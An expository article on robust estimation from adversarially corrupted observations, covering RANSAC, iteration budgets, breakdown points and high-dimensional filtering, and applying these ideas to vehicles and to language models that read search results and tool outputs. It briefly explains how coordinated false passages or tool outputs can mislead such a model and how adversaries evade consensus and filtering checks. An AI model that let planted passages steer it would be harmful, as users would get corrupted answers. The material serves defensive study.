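# Robust estimation from adversarially corrupted observations in AI perception and tool use

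## How an estimator decides which observations to discard

Robust estimation is the branch of statistics concerned with recovering a quantity from observations when some of them are false. Ordinary estimation treats every observation as the truth plus a little noise and averages the noise away. A robust estimator allows for some observations being unrelated to the truth and looks for the answer that the rest support. Statisticians such as Peter Huber, John Tukey and Peter Rousseeuw built the classical theory. Computer vision researchers adopted and partly reinvented it because programs that detect features in images often make gross mistakes. The same problem now arises wherever a machine acts on evidence it cannot check, and in some of those cases an adversary supplies false observations to make the machine get the answer wrong.

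An observation is one item of evidence, such as a sensor reading, a pair of matched image points, a message from another vehicle, a passage from a search engine, or the output of a software tool. An inlier is an observation that fits the true model within a set tolerance, and an outlier is one that does not. The estimator has to infer these labels while estimating the model, and each depends on the other. Stewart (1999), in *Robust Parameter Estimation in Computer Vision*, gives the example of fitting a line, where you cannot know which points belong to the line until you know where it runs.

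### Seven points and a line

*Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) includes an example small enough to check by hand. It has seven points: (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (10,2). The first six are valid and lie on or near the line y = x, and the last is a gross error. The task is to find the line, given that no valid point is more than 0.8 units from it.

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the vertical gap between an observation and the line. On all seven points it gives y = 1.48 + 0.16x, which is nearly flat. The bad point lies 8 units from the line y = x, and because residuals are squared, one residual of 8 adds as much to the sum as 64 residuals of 1. The fitted line therefore shifts toward the bad point, even though it then fits the six good points worse.

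The obvious repair, deleting the point with the largest residual and fitting again, makes things worse here. The flat line passes 1.06 units from the gross error but 1.89 units from the valid point (4,4), so the procedure deletes (4,4) first, then (3,3), then (0,0). The four remaining points all lie within 0.8 units of the line, so the procedure stops with the gross error still in the data and a line of y = 1.51 + 0.06x. Fischler and Bolles saw the same failure on a larger problem, locating a camera from 20 landmarks of which five were badly misplaced. The deletion rule stopped with three of the five still included.

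### RANSAC

Random sample consensus (RANSAC) starts from as few observations as possible and adds others that agree with them.

1. Draw k observations at random, where k is the smallest number that determines a model (two points for a line, three for a circle).
2. Fit the model to those k observations alone.
3. Compare every observation with the fitted model. The ones within the tolerance form its consensus set.
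4. If the consensus set is large enough, go on to the refit. If not, draw a new sample and try again. When the permitted number of draws runs out, take the model with the largest consensus set, or report failure.
5. Refit the model to the whole consensus set, usually by least squares, which is reasonable once the gross errors are out.

The seven points allow 21 different pairs. As a worked check, ten of those pairs consist of two points exactly on y = x, and the line through any of them has six points within 0.8 units. A line through the gross error and any one of the other points never collects more than three. The method therefore finds the right line as soon as it draws one of the ten pairs, which takes about two attempts on average. A least-squares refit to the six points then gives y = 0.92x. (These counts measure distance at right angles to the line. Measured vertically, (3,2) misses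 y = x by a full unit and falls outside the tolerance, a detail that matters again below.)

Choosing the tolerance requires some knowledge of the noise. The tolerance has to be wide enough to admit a valid observation with an ordinary measurement error and narrow enough to exclude everything else. Fischler and Bolles suggested finding it experimentally, by perturbing the data, computing the model, measuring the resulting errors, and setting the tolerance one or two standard deviations above their average. In later work the tolerance is usually τ = qσ, a fixed multiple q of the noise level σ, so anyone who sets τ is also guessing σ. A bad guess makes the estimate less accurate. In *RANSAC Scoring Done Right*, Pritts, Seegräber and Köser (2026) varied the tolerance over a hundredfold range around its best value on 44,211 pairs of tourist photographs. The median error in the estimated camera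 rotation ranged from about 0.8° to 2.9° for the methods that rely on a tolerance, and plain RANSAC degraded most sharply.

The sample is small because a single outlier can spoil the fit. If a share w of the observations are inliers, a sample of k contains only inliers with probability of about w<sup>k</sup>. When half the observations are outliers, about one sample of two in four is free of them, but only about one sample of eight in 256. The smallest usable k is the number of free parameters in the model divided by the number of independent constraints each observation supplies, rounded up. A line has two parameters and each point supplies one constraint, so k = 2. A homography, which maps a flat surface from one photograph to another, has eight parameters and each matched pair of points supplies two constraints, so k = 4.

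Small samples also have a drawback, because a line through two valid points inherits the noise in both, and if the points are close together, a tiny error tilts it a long way. The lecture slides *RANSAC* (Chum, Matas and Drbohlav, 2021) show 200 points, 100 of which belong to a line. A line through one pair of valid points collects all 100, but a line through another valid pair collects only 45. Refitting the model to the whole consensus set can recover valid points that the first sample missed. When Fischler and Bolles located 25 landmarks in an aerial photograph, three of them wrongly, the first sample of three gathered a consensus set of 17, which grew to all 22 correct landmarks only after a least-squares refit.

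### What other estimators minimize

RANSAC is a search procedure and, like its competitors, relies on an objective function that defines a good answer. In the formulas below, θ is the model, r<sub>i</sub>(θ) is the residual of observation i, and n is the number of observations.

The median is the oldest of them. For single numbers y<sub>i</sub> it minimizes the sum of absolute distances:

$$\hat m = \arg\min_m \sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - m|$$

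Five thermometers read 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 500. The mean is 108 and the median is 10.1. The median keeps the fifth reading but uses only the fact that it is high, so 500 has the same effect as 11. To fit a model instead of a single number, least median of squares chooses the parameters θ that minimize the median of the squared residuals r<sub>i</sub>(θ)². Stewart explains that up to half the observations can then lie arbitrarily far from the fit without changing the objective's value.

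M-estimators keep the sum from least squares and replace the square with a function ρ that grows more slowly:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho\!\left(\frac{r_i(\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Huber's function of the scaled residual u = r<sub>i</sub>/σ is u²/2 for |u| up to a cutoff c and c|u| − c²/2 beyond it. In practice, a program solves the problem by repeated weighted least squares. Under Huber's function, an observation's weight is 1 up to the cutoff and c/|u| beyond it, so a distant observation loses influence but never all of it. Beaton and Tukey's function gives a weight of (1 − (u/a)²)² for |u| up to a second constant a and zero beyond it, which amounts to discarding the observation. However, the objective then has several local minima, and the solution depends on the starting estimate. Stewart calls an outlier like (10,2), which is far from the other points along the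 horizontal axis as well as off the line, a leverage point. Such a point is especially dangerous because the fit can settle in a local minimum where the line passes through it.

Least trimmed squares makes the choice explicit. It attaches to each observation a switch z<sub>i</sub> that is either 0 or 1, and minimizes over the switches and the model together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, r_i(\theta)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i = wn$$

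The estimator keeps the wn observations that fit best, where n is the number of observations and w is the fraction to keep. On the seven points with six to keep, dropping (10,2) leaves a sum of squares of 0.77, while dropping any other point leaves at least 4.2, so the estimator correctly drops (10,2). Its weakness is that someone has to supply w. If w is set to discard one observation and there are no outliers, the estimator discards a good observation.

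Truncated least squares needs a tolerance instead of a count:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\!\left(r_i(\theta)^2,\ \tau^2\right)$$

Each observation adds its squared residual, capped at τ², to the objective. Once an observation exceeds the cap, it adds the same amount however large its residual is, so it stops affecting the fit.

Consensus maximization uses the same tolerance and simply counts:

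$$\max_{\theta,\,z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i\, r_i(\theta)^2 \le \tau^2$$

Truncated least squares and consensus maximization can select different lines, as the seven points show when residuals are measured vertically with τ = 0.8. Truncated least squares selects y = x exactly. That line incurs the maximum penalty of 0.64 twice, once for (10,2) and once for the valid point (3,2), for a total of 1.28, whereas adjusting the line to fit (3,2) would raise the total to 1.41. Consensus maximization selects a line such as y = 0.92x, because six points lie within 0.8 of it and only five lie that close to y = x. RANSAC approximates consensus maximization by trying only lines through two observed points. None of those lines has more than five points within 0.8 in this example, so RANSAC does not always reach the maximum.

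No efficient exact method is known for the general case. Carlone (2022) collects the hardness results in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*. Least trimmed squares is NP-hard, and for truncated least squares and consensus maximization, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution in the worst case. The choice of score seems to matter less in practice than the variety of scores suggests. Pritts and colleagues report that several refined scores, including truncated squares, perform almost identically when the tolerance is properly tuned, and that only plain inlier counting is measurably worse.

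### Noise, scattered outliers and an adversary

Random noise is the harmless case. Each observation misses by a small amount in a random direction, and the errors cancel as observations accumulate.

Scattered outliers do not cancel out, because they can be of any size. Fischler and Bolles traced them to classification errors, in which a program mistakes one part of an image for another. These errors are manageable because they rarely agree with one another. If each false observation has a probability below one half of falling, by accident, within the tolerance of a given wrong model, the chance that five observations beyond the original sample all do so is below 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. Fischler and Bolles used this argument to decide how large a consensus set must be to be trusted.

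The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it is valid only if the false observations are independent of one another. An adversary can invalidate it by writing five that fit the same wrong model. False observations can also fit the same wrong model without an adversary. Carlone gives the example of a robot that estimates its own motion from camera images while a large object moves across the view. Most of the tracked points may be on the object, and those points are perfectly consistent with the same wrong motion. An adversary is still the worse problem, because it can look at the data first and choose the false observations that do the most harm.

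Theorists formalize this as the strong adversary model, also called the strong contamination model. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) defines it as follows. The algorithm first specifies the number of observations it wants, n, and n honest observations are drawn independently from the true distribution. An adversary with unlimited computing power inspects all of them and replaces any εn (rounded up) with anything it likes. The algorithm sees only the altered set and does not know which observations changed. In the notation used here, ε is 1 − w.

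The strong adversary can do things that the adversaries in two weaker models cannot. In Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a bad distribution that the adversary fixed in advance. In the oblivious model, which *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) places between Huber's model and the strong one, the adversary can coordinate its false observations with each other but must choose them before the honest ones appear. The strong adversary can coordinate its false observations after seeing the honest ones. It can also delete honest observations, while Huber's adversary can only add false ones, a difference that *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) emphasizes. Out of 1,000 observations with ε = 0.1, the strong adversary can remove the 100 honest ones that most plainly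 contradict its preferred answer and replace them with 100 that support it.

Carlone adopts this model for robot perception without claiming that bad image matches are hostile. A guarantee that holds in the worst case also holds in milder ones. But the model takes ε, the fraction of corrupted observations, as given, and in a real system that fraction is often disputed. If one person can easily pose as many sources, a theorem that assumes an adversary controls 10% of the observations provides no way to check that assumption.

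### From points to vehicles, documents and tools

The same structure appears in settings that share no equipment and hardly any vocabulary.

| Setting | Observation | Model | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | a pair of matched points in two images | the geometric relation between the images | the predicted point falls within a few pixels of the matched one |
| Vehicle using messages from others | one reported object with its position | the objects actually on the road | the reported positions lie within a set distance |
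| Language model reading search results | a retrieved passage | the answer to the question | the passage supports that answer |
| Language model calling tools | a tool's output | the state of the file, account or system in question | the output is what that state would produce |

In camera problems, the residual is a distance in pixels. Fischler and Bolles designed RANSAC for a related task, working out where a camera stood from a single image of landmarks whose positions are known. Barath (2025), in *SupeRANSAC*, still describes RANSAC as the standard approach to matched image points. Each task has a known sample size: three matches to place a camera among known 3D points, four for a homography, and seven or eight for the fundamental matrix, which relates two views from cameras whose internal settings are unknown.

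The method suits vehicle reports nearly as well, because positions are numbers and two reports of the same car differ by a measurable distance, such as half a metre. Missing reports are harder to handle. A point in a plane is either near a line or not, but when a vehicle fails to report a pedestrian, a lorry may have blocked its view. The estimator must therefore account for what each vehicle could have seen before it counts disagreements.

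The analogy is weaker for language models because free text has no numerical residual. A passage that dates an event to 1912 agrees with another that says 1912, but whether "shortly before the war" agrees with both depends on who is judging. One substitute is to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distances between vectors. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) does this for several answers sampled from one model. It computes a weighted centre, which similar answers pull towards themselves, and uses that centre to pick among the candidates. These distances don't have the same meaning as pixel errors, because contradictory answers such as "The drug was approved" and "the drug was not approved" can have vectors that are close together.

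Another substitute is to compare only the final answers. *Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) comes nearest to RANSAC in form. Its method groups retrieved documents into subsets, has the model answer from each subset, and combines the outputs into a consensus answer. The paper states that this requires a majority of the subsets to support the correct answer, while irrelevant or noisy ones lead to answers that diverge. This is the same assumption that outliers are scattered, applied to documents.

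The assumption that false observations rarely agree is weaker for documents than for image points. A false image match can land anywhere in a picture of several million pixels, so two false matches seldom coincide. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken source gives the same one. Web authors also copy from each other, so the same mistake can appear on many pages. Sampling is mostly unnecessary too, because a single passage is often enough to state an answer. The sample size k is then 1, and the procedure reduces to a vote.

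Tool outputs fall somewhere in between, because some, such as prices and file sizes, are numbers that one can compare within a tolerance, and others, such as error messages, are not. A language model reads text from web pages and tools in the same stream as its instructions, so a false passage can change how the model treats all the other passages. This has no counterpart in geometry, where the point (10,2) could shift the fitted line but could not alter the program that counted inliers.

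## How many random samples a consensus method needs

RANSAC can succeed only if at least one of its random samples is free of outliers, so someone has to decide how many samples to draw. Fischler and Bolles derived a formula for this number in 1981, and almost every later version of the method still uses it. The formula has a small error that matters when there are few observations.

### The iteration formula

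Call a sample clean if all k of its observations are inliers, and let P be the probability that a random sample is clean. One sample fails to be clean with probability 1 − P, and N independent samples all fail with probability (1 − P)<sup>N</sup>. If the program is to draw at least one clean sample with probability s, that product can be at most 1 − s:

$$(1-P)^N \le 1-s$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − P), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the budget:

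$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-s)}{\log(1-P)}, \qquad P \approx w^k$$

If half the points lie on the line, P is 0.25. The probability that 16 samples all fail is 0.75<sup>16</sup> = 0.01002, slightly above a 1% target, so the program needs 17. The table below lists N, calculated for s = 0.99 and rounded up.

| Inlier ratio w | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
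| 0.7 | 7 | 17 | 26 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 72 | 146 | 588 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 567 | 1,893 | 21,055 |
| 0.2 | 113 | 2,876 | 14,389 | 359,777 |

The number of observations in each sample, k, matters a great deal when inliers are scarce. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does the same calculation for a fundamental matrix fitted from eight matches and gets 70,188 samples at 30% inliers. Fitting the same matrix from seven matches takes less than a third as many. The success probability s has less effect, because raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 requires only 54% more samples, whatever w and k are. When k = 1, as when a single retrieved passage is enough to answer a question, seven draws are enough if half the passages are right. In experiments described later, the same formula sets how many groups of neighbours a vehicle must try when it decides which neighbours to believe.

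When P is small, log(1 − P) is close to −P, so N is about 4.6/P for s = 0.99. A full run therefore contains about 4.6 clean samples on average. For s = 0.95, Raguram, Chum and colleagues give an average of about three in *USAC*, a survey of RANSAC variants with a software library. Having more than one clean sample is useful because some clean samples produce poor models.

### Sampling without replacement

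The approximation P ≈ w<sup>k</sup> would be exact if the program put each observation back before drawing the next. It doesn't, because a line needs two different points. Once the program has drawn one inlier, the remaining observations contain a slightly smaller share of inliers. Counting the clean samples among all possible samples gives the exact probability:

$$P = \frac{\binom{wn}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{wn-i}{n-i}$$

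Here wn is the number of inliers, and P is zero if there are fewer than k of them. Suppose there are 20 observations, 8 of them inliers, with k = 4 and a target failure rate of 1%. The usual formula gives a probability of 0.4<sup>4</sup> = 0.0256 that a sample is clean, and so a budget of 178 samples. The exact probability is 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 × 5/17 = 0.0144, which requires 317. A program that stops at 178 has a 7.5% chance of never drawing a clean sample.

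Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, worked out how much error this approximation causes. It overestimates the probability of drawing an outlier-free sample whenever k is more than 1 and there is at least one outlier, because every factor after the first is smaller than w. The error shrinks as n grows, which helps to explain why it attracted so little attention. They checked the source code of 22 open-source projects, including OpenCV and scikit-learn, and found the correct probability in only two. One was the USAC library, although the USAC paper gives the approximate formula.

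Chum and Matas (2005) had already given the exact product in *Matching with PROSAC*, with w<sup>k</sup> as an approximation to it. Their program evidently used the exact version. They ran standard RANSAC 100 times on one pair of photographs of the Great Wall of China, with 250 matches and k = 7, and reported that it drew between 97,702 and 126,069 samples. The product formula gives exactly these numbers at s = 0.95 for 59 and 57 inliers, respectively. The usual formula gives about 93,500 for 57 inliers. More recently, *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026) also used the exact probability, while Pritts and colleagues kept the approximation.

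To test whether the difference affects results, Schönberger and colleagues fitted lines and ellipses to synthetic points, with 100,000 random problems for each setting and s = 0.99. Each problem consisted of noisy points from a known shape and outliers scattered uniformly over a square. They ran plain RANSAC with each stopping rule and measured how far points on the true shape lay from the fitted one. They summarised these distances as an area under the curve (AUC) from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of points within a given distance of the fitted shape, averaged over all distances up to a threshold.

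| Shape | k | n | Inlier ratio | Extra iterations with the exact rule | Relative gain in AUC, loosest threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| Line | 2 | 50 | 0.2 | 7.2% | 1.05% |
| Ellipse | 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 7.7% | 1.39% |
| Ellipse | 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 49.4% | 6.10% |

The 6.1% in the last row is a relative gain, from a score of 31.2 to 33.1. The paper describes it as recovering 6.1% more ellipses, which is a loose reading of an averaged score. The two formulas alone predict about 55% more iterations in that case, compared with the 49.4% measured. Schönberger and colleagues attribute such mismatches to effects their theory leaves out, such as noise in the inliers.

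The next tests used real photographs and changed only the stopping rule in PoseLib, a library for estimating camera positions. With 20 matches per image pair and s = 0.95, the homography score at the loosest threshold rose from 9.94 to 10.91, and the average run took 0.7 milliseconds instead of 0.2. With 100 matches the score rose from 25.19 to 25.20, and with 1,000 it did not change. Scores for locating a camera among known 3D points, where k is only 3, barely rose even with 20 matches (93.62 to 93.71). Raising s helps less than correcting the formula. With 20 matches, the usual rule at s = 0.99 scored only 10.53 on homographies, and a higher s also adds unnecessary samples to easy problems.

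So the correction is negligible for an image with a thousand matches. It is worth applying when n is around 20 and k is more than 1, which is roughly the case for a car that receives messages from a dozen neighbours.

### Choosing the budget during the run

Both versions of the formula need w, which nobody usually knows in advance. One option is to assume the worst inlier ratio that could plausibly occur and always pay for it. The more common option is adaptive stopping, which Raguram and colleagues set out as a short loop:

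1. Start with a large budget based on a pessimistic value of w.
2. Draw a sample, fit a model and count its consensus set.
3. If this is the largest consensus set so far, store the model, set w to the size of the set divided by n, and recompute N.
4. Stop when the number of samples drawn reaches N.

Suppose there are 1,000 matches, k = 4 and s = 0.99. An early model fits 200 matches, and the usual formula gives a budget of 2,876 samples. A later model fits 350, and the budget falls to 305. If the ninetieth sample then yields a model that fits 500, the budget falls to 72, and the program stops because it has already drawn 90. A new best model appears only about log N times in N samples, so recalculating the budget takes almost no computation.

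While the best model so far is only a rough version of the true one, its consensus set tends to be too small. The program then underestimates w and draws more samples than it needs, which is the safe direction for an error. A large consensus set around a wrong model raises the estimate of w and shortens the run. The theory of false majorities covers the consequences.

Systems that must answer by a deadline replace the rule with a fixed number of iterations. Raguram and colleagues point out that this changes the goal from finding the best model with a stated confidence to finding the best one in the time allowed, and that the system may sometimes be unable to find a good solution.

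Outside information about which observations are likely to be right can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. PROSAC (progressive sample consensus), Chum and Matas's method, ranks image matches by how similar the matched patches look and samples from the top of the ranking first. On the Great Wall pair, it needed nine samples on average, compared with 106,534 for standard RANSAC. On a photograph of a plant with 51 inliers among 559 matches, PROSAC found the answer after 3,576 samples, while RANSAC would have needed about 84 million.

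The saving depends on how well the matches are ranked. When Chum and Matas shuffled the Great Wall matches, PROSAC's average rose to 61,263. In another scene, a mug had moved between the two photographs. Matches on the mug ranked high because they looked excellent, but all of them were outliers for the background's motion. An adversary who can make false observations look convincing would get them sampled first.

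### Rejecting bad models early

Most of the models that RANSAC fits come from contaminated samples and match very few observations, yet the basic method still compares each model with all n observations. In an example from lecture slides by Chum and colleagues, 10% of 10,000 points lie on the line. RANSAC needs 100 samples on average to find a clean pair, so it makes a million comparisons. The program can instead check each model against two random points first and drop it unless both fit. A good model passes this check only one time in a hundred, so the program needs 10,000 samples instead of 100. But if a bad model fits a random point 3% of the time, nearly all bad models fail after one or two comparisons, and the total falls to about 120,000 comparisons.

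The statistician Abraham Wald had already found a better way to make such decisions. His sequential probability ratio test served industrial inspectors who wanted to judge a batch of goods from as few items as possible. *Randomized RANSAC with Sequential Probability Ratio Test* adapts it to checking models. Let δ be the probability that an observation fits a bad model by accident. The program checks observations one at a time and keeps a running ratio λ, which starts at 1:

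$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda \times \begin{cases} \delta / w & \text{if the observation fits} \\ (1-\delta)/(1-w) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The ratio λ is the probability of the results so far under a bad model divided by their probability under a good one. If λ exceeds a threshold A, the program rejects the model and draws a new sample. It never accepts a model early, because the stopping rule depends on the full size of the consensus set.

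For another Great Wall pair, with 514 matches, the paper gives w = 0.28 and δ = 0.014. Each match that fits divides λ by 20, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 1.37. With A = 100, chosen here for illustration, 15 misses in a row are enough to reject a model. Wald proved that the chance of rejecting a good model is at most 1/A, which is 1% here.

Wrongly rejecting a good model adds run time but does not change the target s. If the test rejects good models with probability α, the program replaces P in the iteration formula with P(1 − α) and draws a few more samples. On the Great Wall pair, the average number of samples rose from 48,085 to 55,796, but the number of matches checked per model fell from 507 to about 16, and the run time dropped from 667 to 178 milliseconds. Across six image problems, the test made RANSAC 2.8 to 10.9 times faster. The test relies on δ being small, meaning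 that observations seldom fit a wrong model. A wrong model that fits many false observations passes the test as a true one would.

### Agreement by chance and by design

RANSAC always finds a largest consensus set, even when the data contain no true model. Two photographs of different buildings still produce matches, and some model will fit more of them than any other. Several methods therefore test whether the largest set has more members than chance would explain.

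PROSAC's non-randomness criterion accepts a consensus set only if a wrong model would produce a set at least that large less than 5% of the time. A wrong model automatically fits the k observations used to compute it and fits each of the others with a small probability β, so the number of additional inliers follows a binomial distribution. For example, with 100 observations, k = 4 and β = 1%, a wrong model gains about one additional inlier on average. It gains three or more 7.2% of the time and four or more 1.6% of the time, so the smallest acceptable set has eight members, the original four plus four additional inliers.

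This threshold suits a single wrong model, but RANSAC tries hundreds of models and keeps the best. If it tries 500 wrong models, at least one is almost certain to gather eight inliers by chance. *VSAC* (Ivashechkin, Barath and Matas, 2021) corrects for the number of attempts. If F(I) is the probability that one wrong model gathers at most I chance inliers, the probability that all N wrong models do so is F(I)<sup>N</sup>, which *VSAC* requires to be close to 1. In the example, 500 attempts raise the smallest acceptable set from eight inliers to eleven. Fischler and Bolles's estimate of 3% for five accidental agreements needs the same correction, because a run that tries 100 wrong models would produce about three such cases on average.

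Another family of tests, known as a contrario methods, starts from the assumption that all the observations are random and calculates how many equally good agreements one would then expect to see. Moisan, Moulon and Monasse (2012), in *Automatic Homographic Registration of a Pair of Images*, call this the number of false alarms (NFA). For a consensus set of j observations and a model with one solution per sample, it is

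$$\text{NFA} = (n-k)\binom{n}{j}\binom{j}{k}\,p^{\,j-k}$$

where p is the probability that a random observation falls within the tolerance. The last factor is the chance that all the observations outside the sample agree with the model. The other factors count the ways in which such a set could have turned up: the possible sizes, the possible sets of that size, and the possible samples within each set. The program can calculate the NFA for every possible tolerance and keep the lowest, which also spares the user from setting τ by hand. It usually accepts a model if the NFA is below 1.

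The NFA falls quickly as more matches agree. With 100 matches in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and a tolerance of two pixels, p is about 0.0000126. Six matches that fit one homography then have an NFA of 271, so they could easily agree by chance. The NFA drops to about 0.11 for seven matches and 0.00003 for eight. On one of their image pairs, Moisan and colleagues found that 146 of 149 matches agreed to within about two pixels, with an NFA near 10<sup>−616</sup>.

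All these calculations, like Fischler and Bolles's, assume that false observations are independent. Moisan and colleagues state openly that correct data agree and incorrect data are random. If an adversary places eight false matches so that they fit one wrong homography, the NFA is still 0.00003. This correctly indicates that coincidence is a bad explanation for the agreement, but not whether the matches agree because they are true or because someone arranged them. If the threshold is stricter, the adversary only has to supply a few more matches.

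Repeated patterns, such as rows of identical windows, also break the assumption, because they produce many false matches that are all shifted in the same way. According to *Determining point correspondences between two views under geometric constraint and photometric consistency*, the consensus step rarely recovers from them. Raguram and colleagues describe a different failure in estimating the fundamental matrix from seven matches. If five of the seven lie on one flat surface, the resulting model is wrong even though it fits every match on that surface.

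Ivashechkin and colleagues try to restore independence by ignoring the observations in the sample itself and counting a cluster of neighbouring points only once. With these changes, their program rejected all of the hundreds of random pairs of unrelated images it was tested on, and none of the genuine pairs in four standard datasets. This is strong evidence that the test works on accidental structure. But the rule detects dependence mainly by position, so an adversary who spread false matches across the image could get each of them counted as independent.

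### What the success probability promises

Descriptions of s sound alike but differ in meaning. Pritts and colleagues define it as the confidence that the program has drawn an all-inlier sample, which is what the derivation supports. Fisher (2002), in *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm*, defines the failure probability as the chance of exiting without a good fit when one exists. *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* similarly treats drawing an all-inlier sample as finding a good model. These stronger descriptions hold only if an all-inlier sample yields a good model and that model has the highest inlier count.

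The seven points from Fischler and Bolles show how a clean sample can yield a bad model. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 contain only valid points, so four draws (treated as independent) include at least one clean pair with probability 0.993. But only ten of the clean pairs produce the line y = x, and the probability that four draws include one of those is about 0.92. The other five clean pairs include the noisy point (3,2), and none of their lines fits more than four points. One of them, (2,2) and (3,2), gives the horizontal line y = 2, which passes through the gross error at (10,2).

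In photographs too, a significant fraction of clean samples often fails to lead to an acceptable solution, as Lebeda, Matas and Chum (2012) report in *Fixing the Locally Optimized RANSAC*. Chum and colleagues say in their slides that, for this reason, RANSAC takes several times longer than the theory predicts. The usual remedy is local optimization, which refits each new best model to the observations around it before the search continues. On photographs of the Eiffel Tower, with s = 0.95 and 10,000 runs, Lebeda and colleagues found that local optimization raised the average consensus set from 61 matches to 67 and cut the average number of samples from 439 to 254. The method brings the actual success rate close to s, provided that the true model has the most support.

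Local optimization cannot ensure that the true model has the most support. VSAC reports two confidences with each answer, one that it found the model with the most support and one that the support did not arise by chance. Both can be near 1 for a false model. Suppose that 40 of 100 points lie on the true line and an adversary has placed 45 on another. For s = 0.99, the formula gives a budget of 27 samples, which gives the program a 99% chance of drawing two points from the true line at least once. Even if the program then recovers the true line perfectly, it will discard that line if it also finds the adversary's, which has five more points.

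## What is proved when most observations are honest

If honest observations outnumber false ones, mathematicians can prove limits on how much an adversary can distort the estimate. The proofs also assume something about how the honest observations are spread, and an adversary can attack that assumption.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted observations that can move its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth (Maunu and Lerman, 2019, *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*).

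The mean has a breakdown point of zero. Adding nM to one of n observations moves the mean by M, and the adversary can make M arbitrarily large. Corrupting a fraction 1/n of the observations is therefore enough to move the mean by any amount, and this fraction tends to zero as n grows.

The median has a breakdown point of one half. Suppose the adversary controls fewer than half of the observations. If the median lay above every honest observation, at least half of all the observations would have to be false, contradicting the assumption. By the same argument, the median cannot lie below every honest observation, so it stays within their range. An adversary who controls half of the observations can move the median arbitrarily far by setting them all to a distant value. With five thermometers, two false readings of 500 leave the median at an honest value, and three move it to 500.

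If an estimator treats all observations alike, and adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate, then an adversary who corrupts half the observations can make its error arbitrarily large. Suppose n/2 honest observations are scattered around the truth μ, and the adversary fills the other half with copies of them shifted up by D. The same list could have come from honest observations around μ + D and an adversary who shifted the copies down by D. The estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least D/2 in one of them. If that is the second case, subtracting D from every observation gives a case in which the truth is μ and the error is just as large. The adversary can make D as large as it likes.

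The condition about constants is needed because an estimator that always returns 7 treats all observations alike and never breaks down. The argument also fails if certain observations are known to be genuine, since only one of the two cases is then possible. Without such knowledge, the obvious attack is to eliminate the honest majority. An adversary who can pose as enough sources to supply half the observations defeats the median and every other estimator the argument covers.

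### Accuracy below the breakdown point

An estimator that hasn't broken down can still be wrong by a bounded amount, and collecting more data does not remove the error. Suppose there is unlimited data, the honest observations follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and 10% of all observations are false. Huber's adversary, who can only add observations, can shift the median up by 0.14 by placing them all above the median. The strong adversary can also delete the lowest honest observations, which increases the median's shift to 0.25.

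*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that when a fraction ε of Gaussian data is corrupted, an error of order ε in estimating the mean is unavoidable. If two Gaussians have means about ε apart, an adversary can add false observations to each that make the two mixtures identical, so no algorithm can tell which mean is true. If the honest distribution is known only to have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the unavoidable error rises to order σ√ε.

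Estimating the mean from corrupted observations requires some assumption about the honest ones. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which one value, equal to the mean, has probability ε and no other value repeats. Without corruption, one can find the mean by waiting until a value appears twice. An adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the observations can remove every copy of that value, which leaves no information about the mean.

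### Why many dimensions are harder

When each observation is a list of d numbers, the simplest generalization of the median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Its error can grow to order ε√d. With 10,000 coordinates, each off by the 0.14 calculated above, the estimate is 14 units from the truth. The geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the observations, can also have an error of order ε√d when the outliers all lie in one direction from the mean. Tukey's version combines the medians along every possible direction and keeps the error at order ε whatever the dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

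Checking each observation separately and deleting those unusually far from the mean does not help much. In 10,000 dimensions, an honest Gaussian observation with variance 1 in each coordinate lies about 100 units from the true mean, because small deviations in many coordinates add up. An adversary can place 10% of the observations exactly 100 units away, all in the same direction. None of them is unusually distant, but together they move the sample mean by about 10 units.

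However, they also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 900, which reveals their presence. A filtering algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most, removes observations that are extreme along it, and repeats until no direction has excessive variance. If a fraction ε of the observations lie a distance x from the rest, they shift the mean by εx and add about εx² to the variance. Once the algorithm has reduced the excess variance to at most v, any remaining outliers can therefore shift the mean by at most about √(εv), which does not depend on d.

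Diakonikolas and Kane credit two groups with the first polynomial-time estimators for such problems, and say that iterative filtering has been the preferred method in practice. Filtering relies on an assumption about how much honest observations normally vary. An adversary would therefore look for a direction in which they vary more than assumed, or keep the added variance just below the threshold for filtering.

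### Relaxing a hard search

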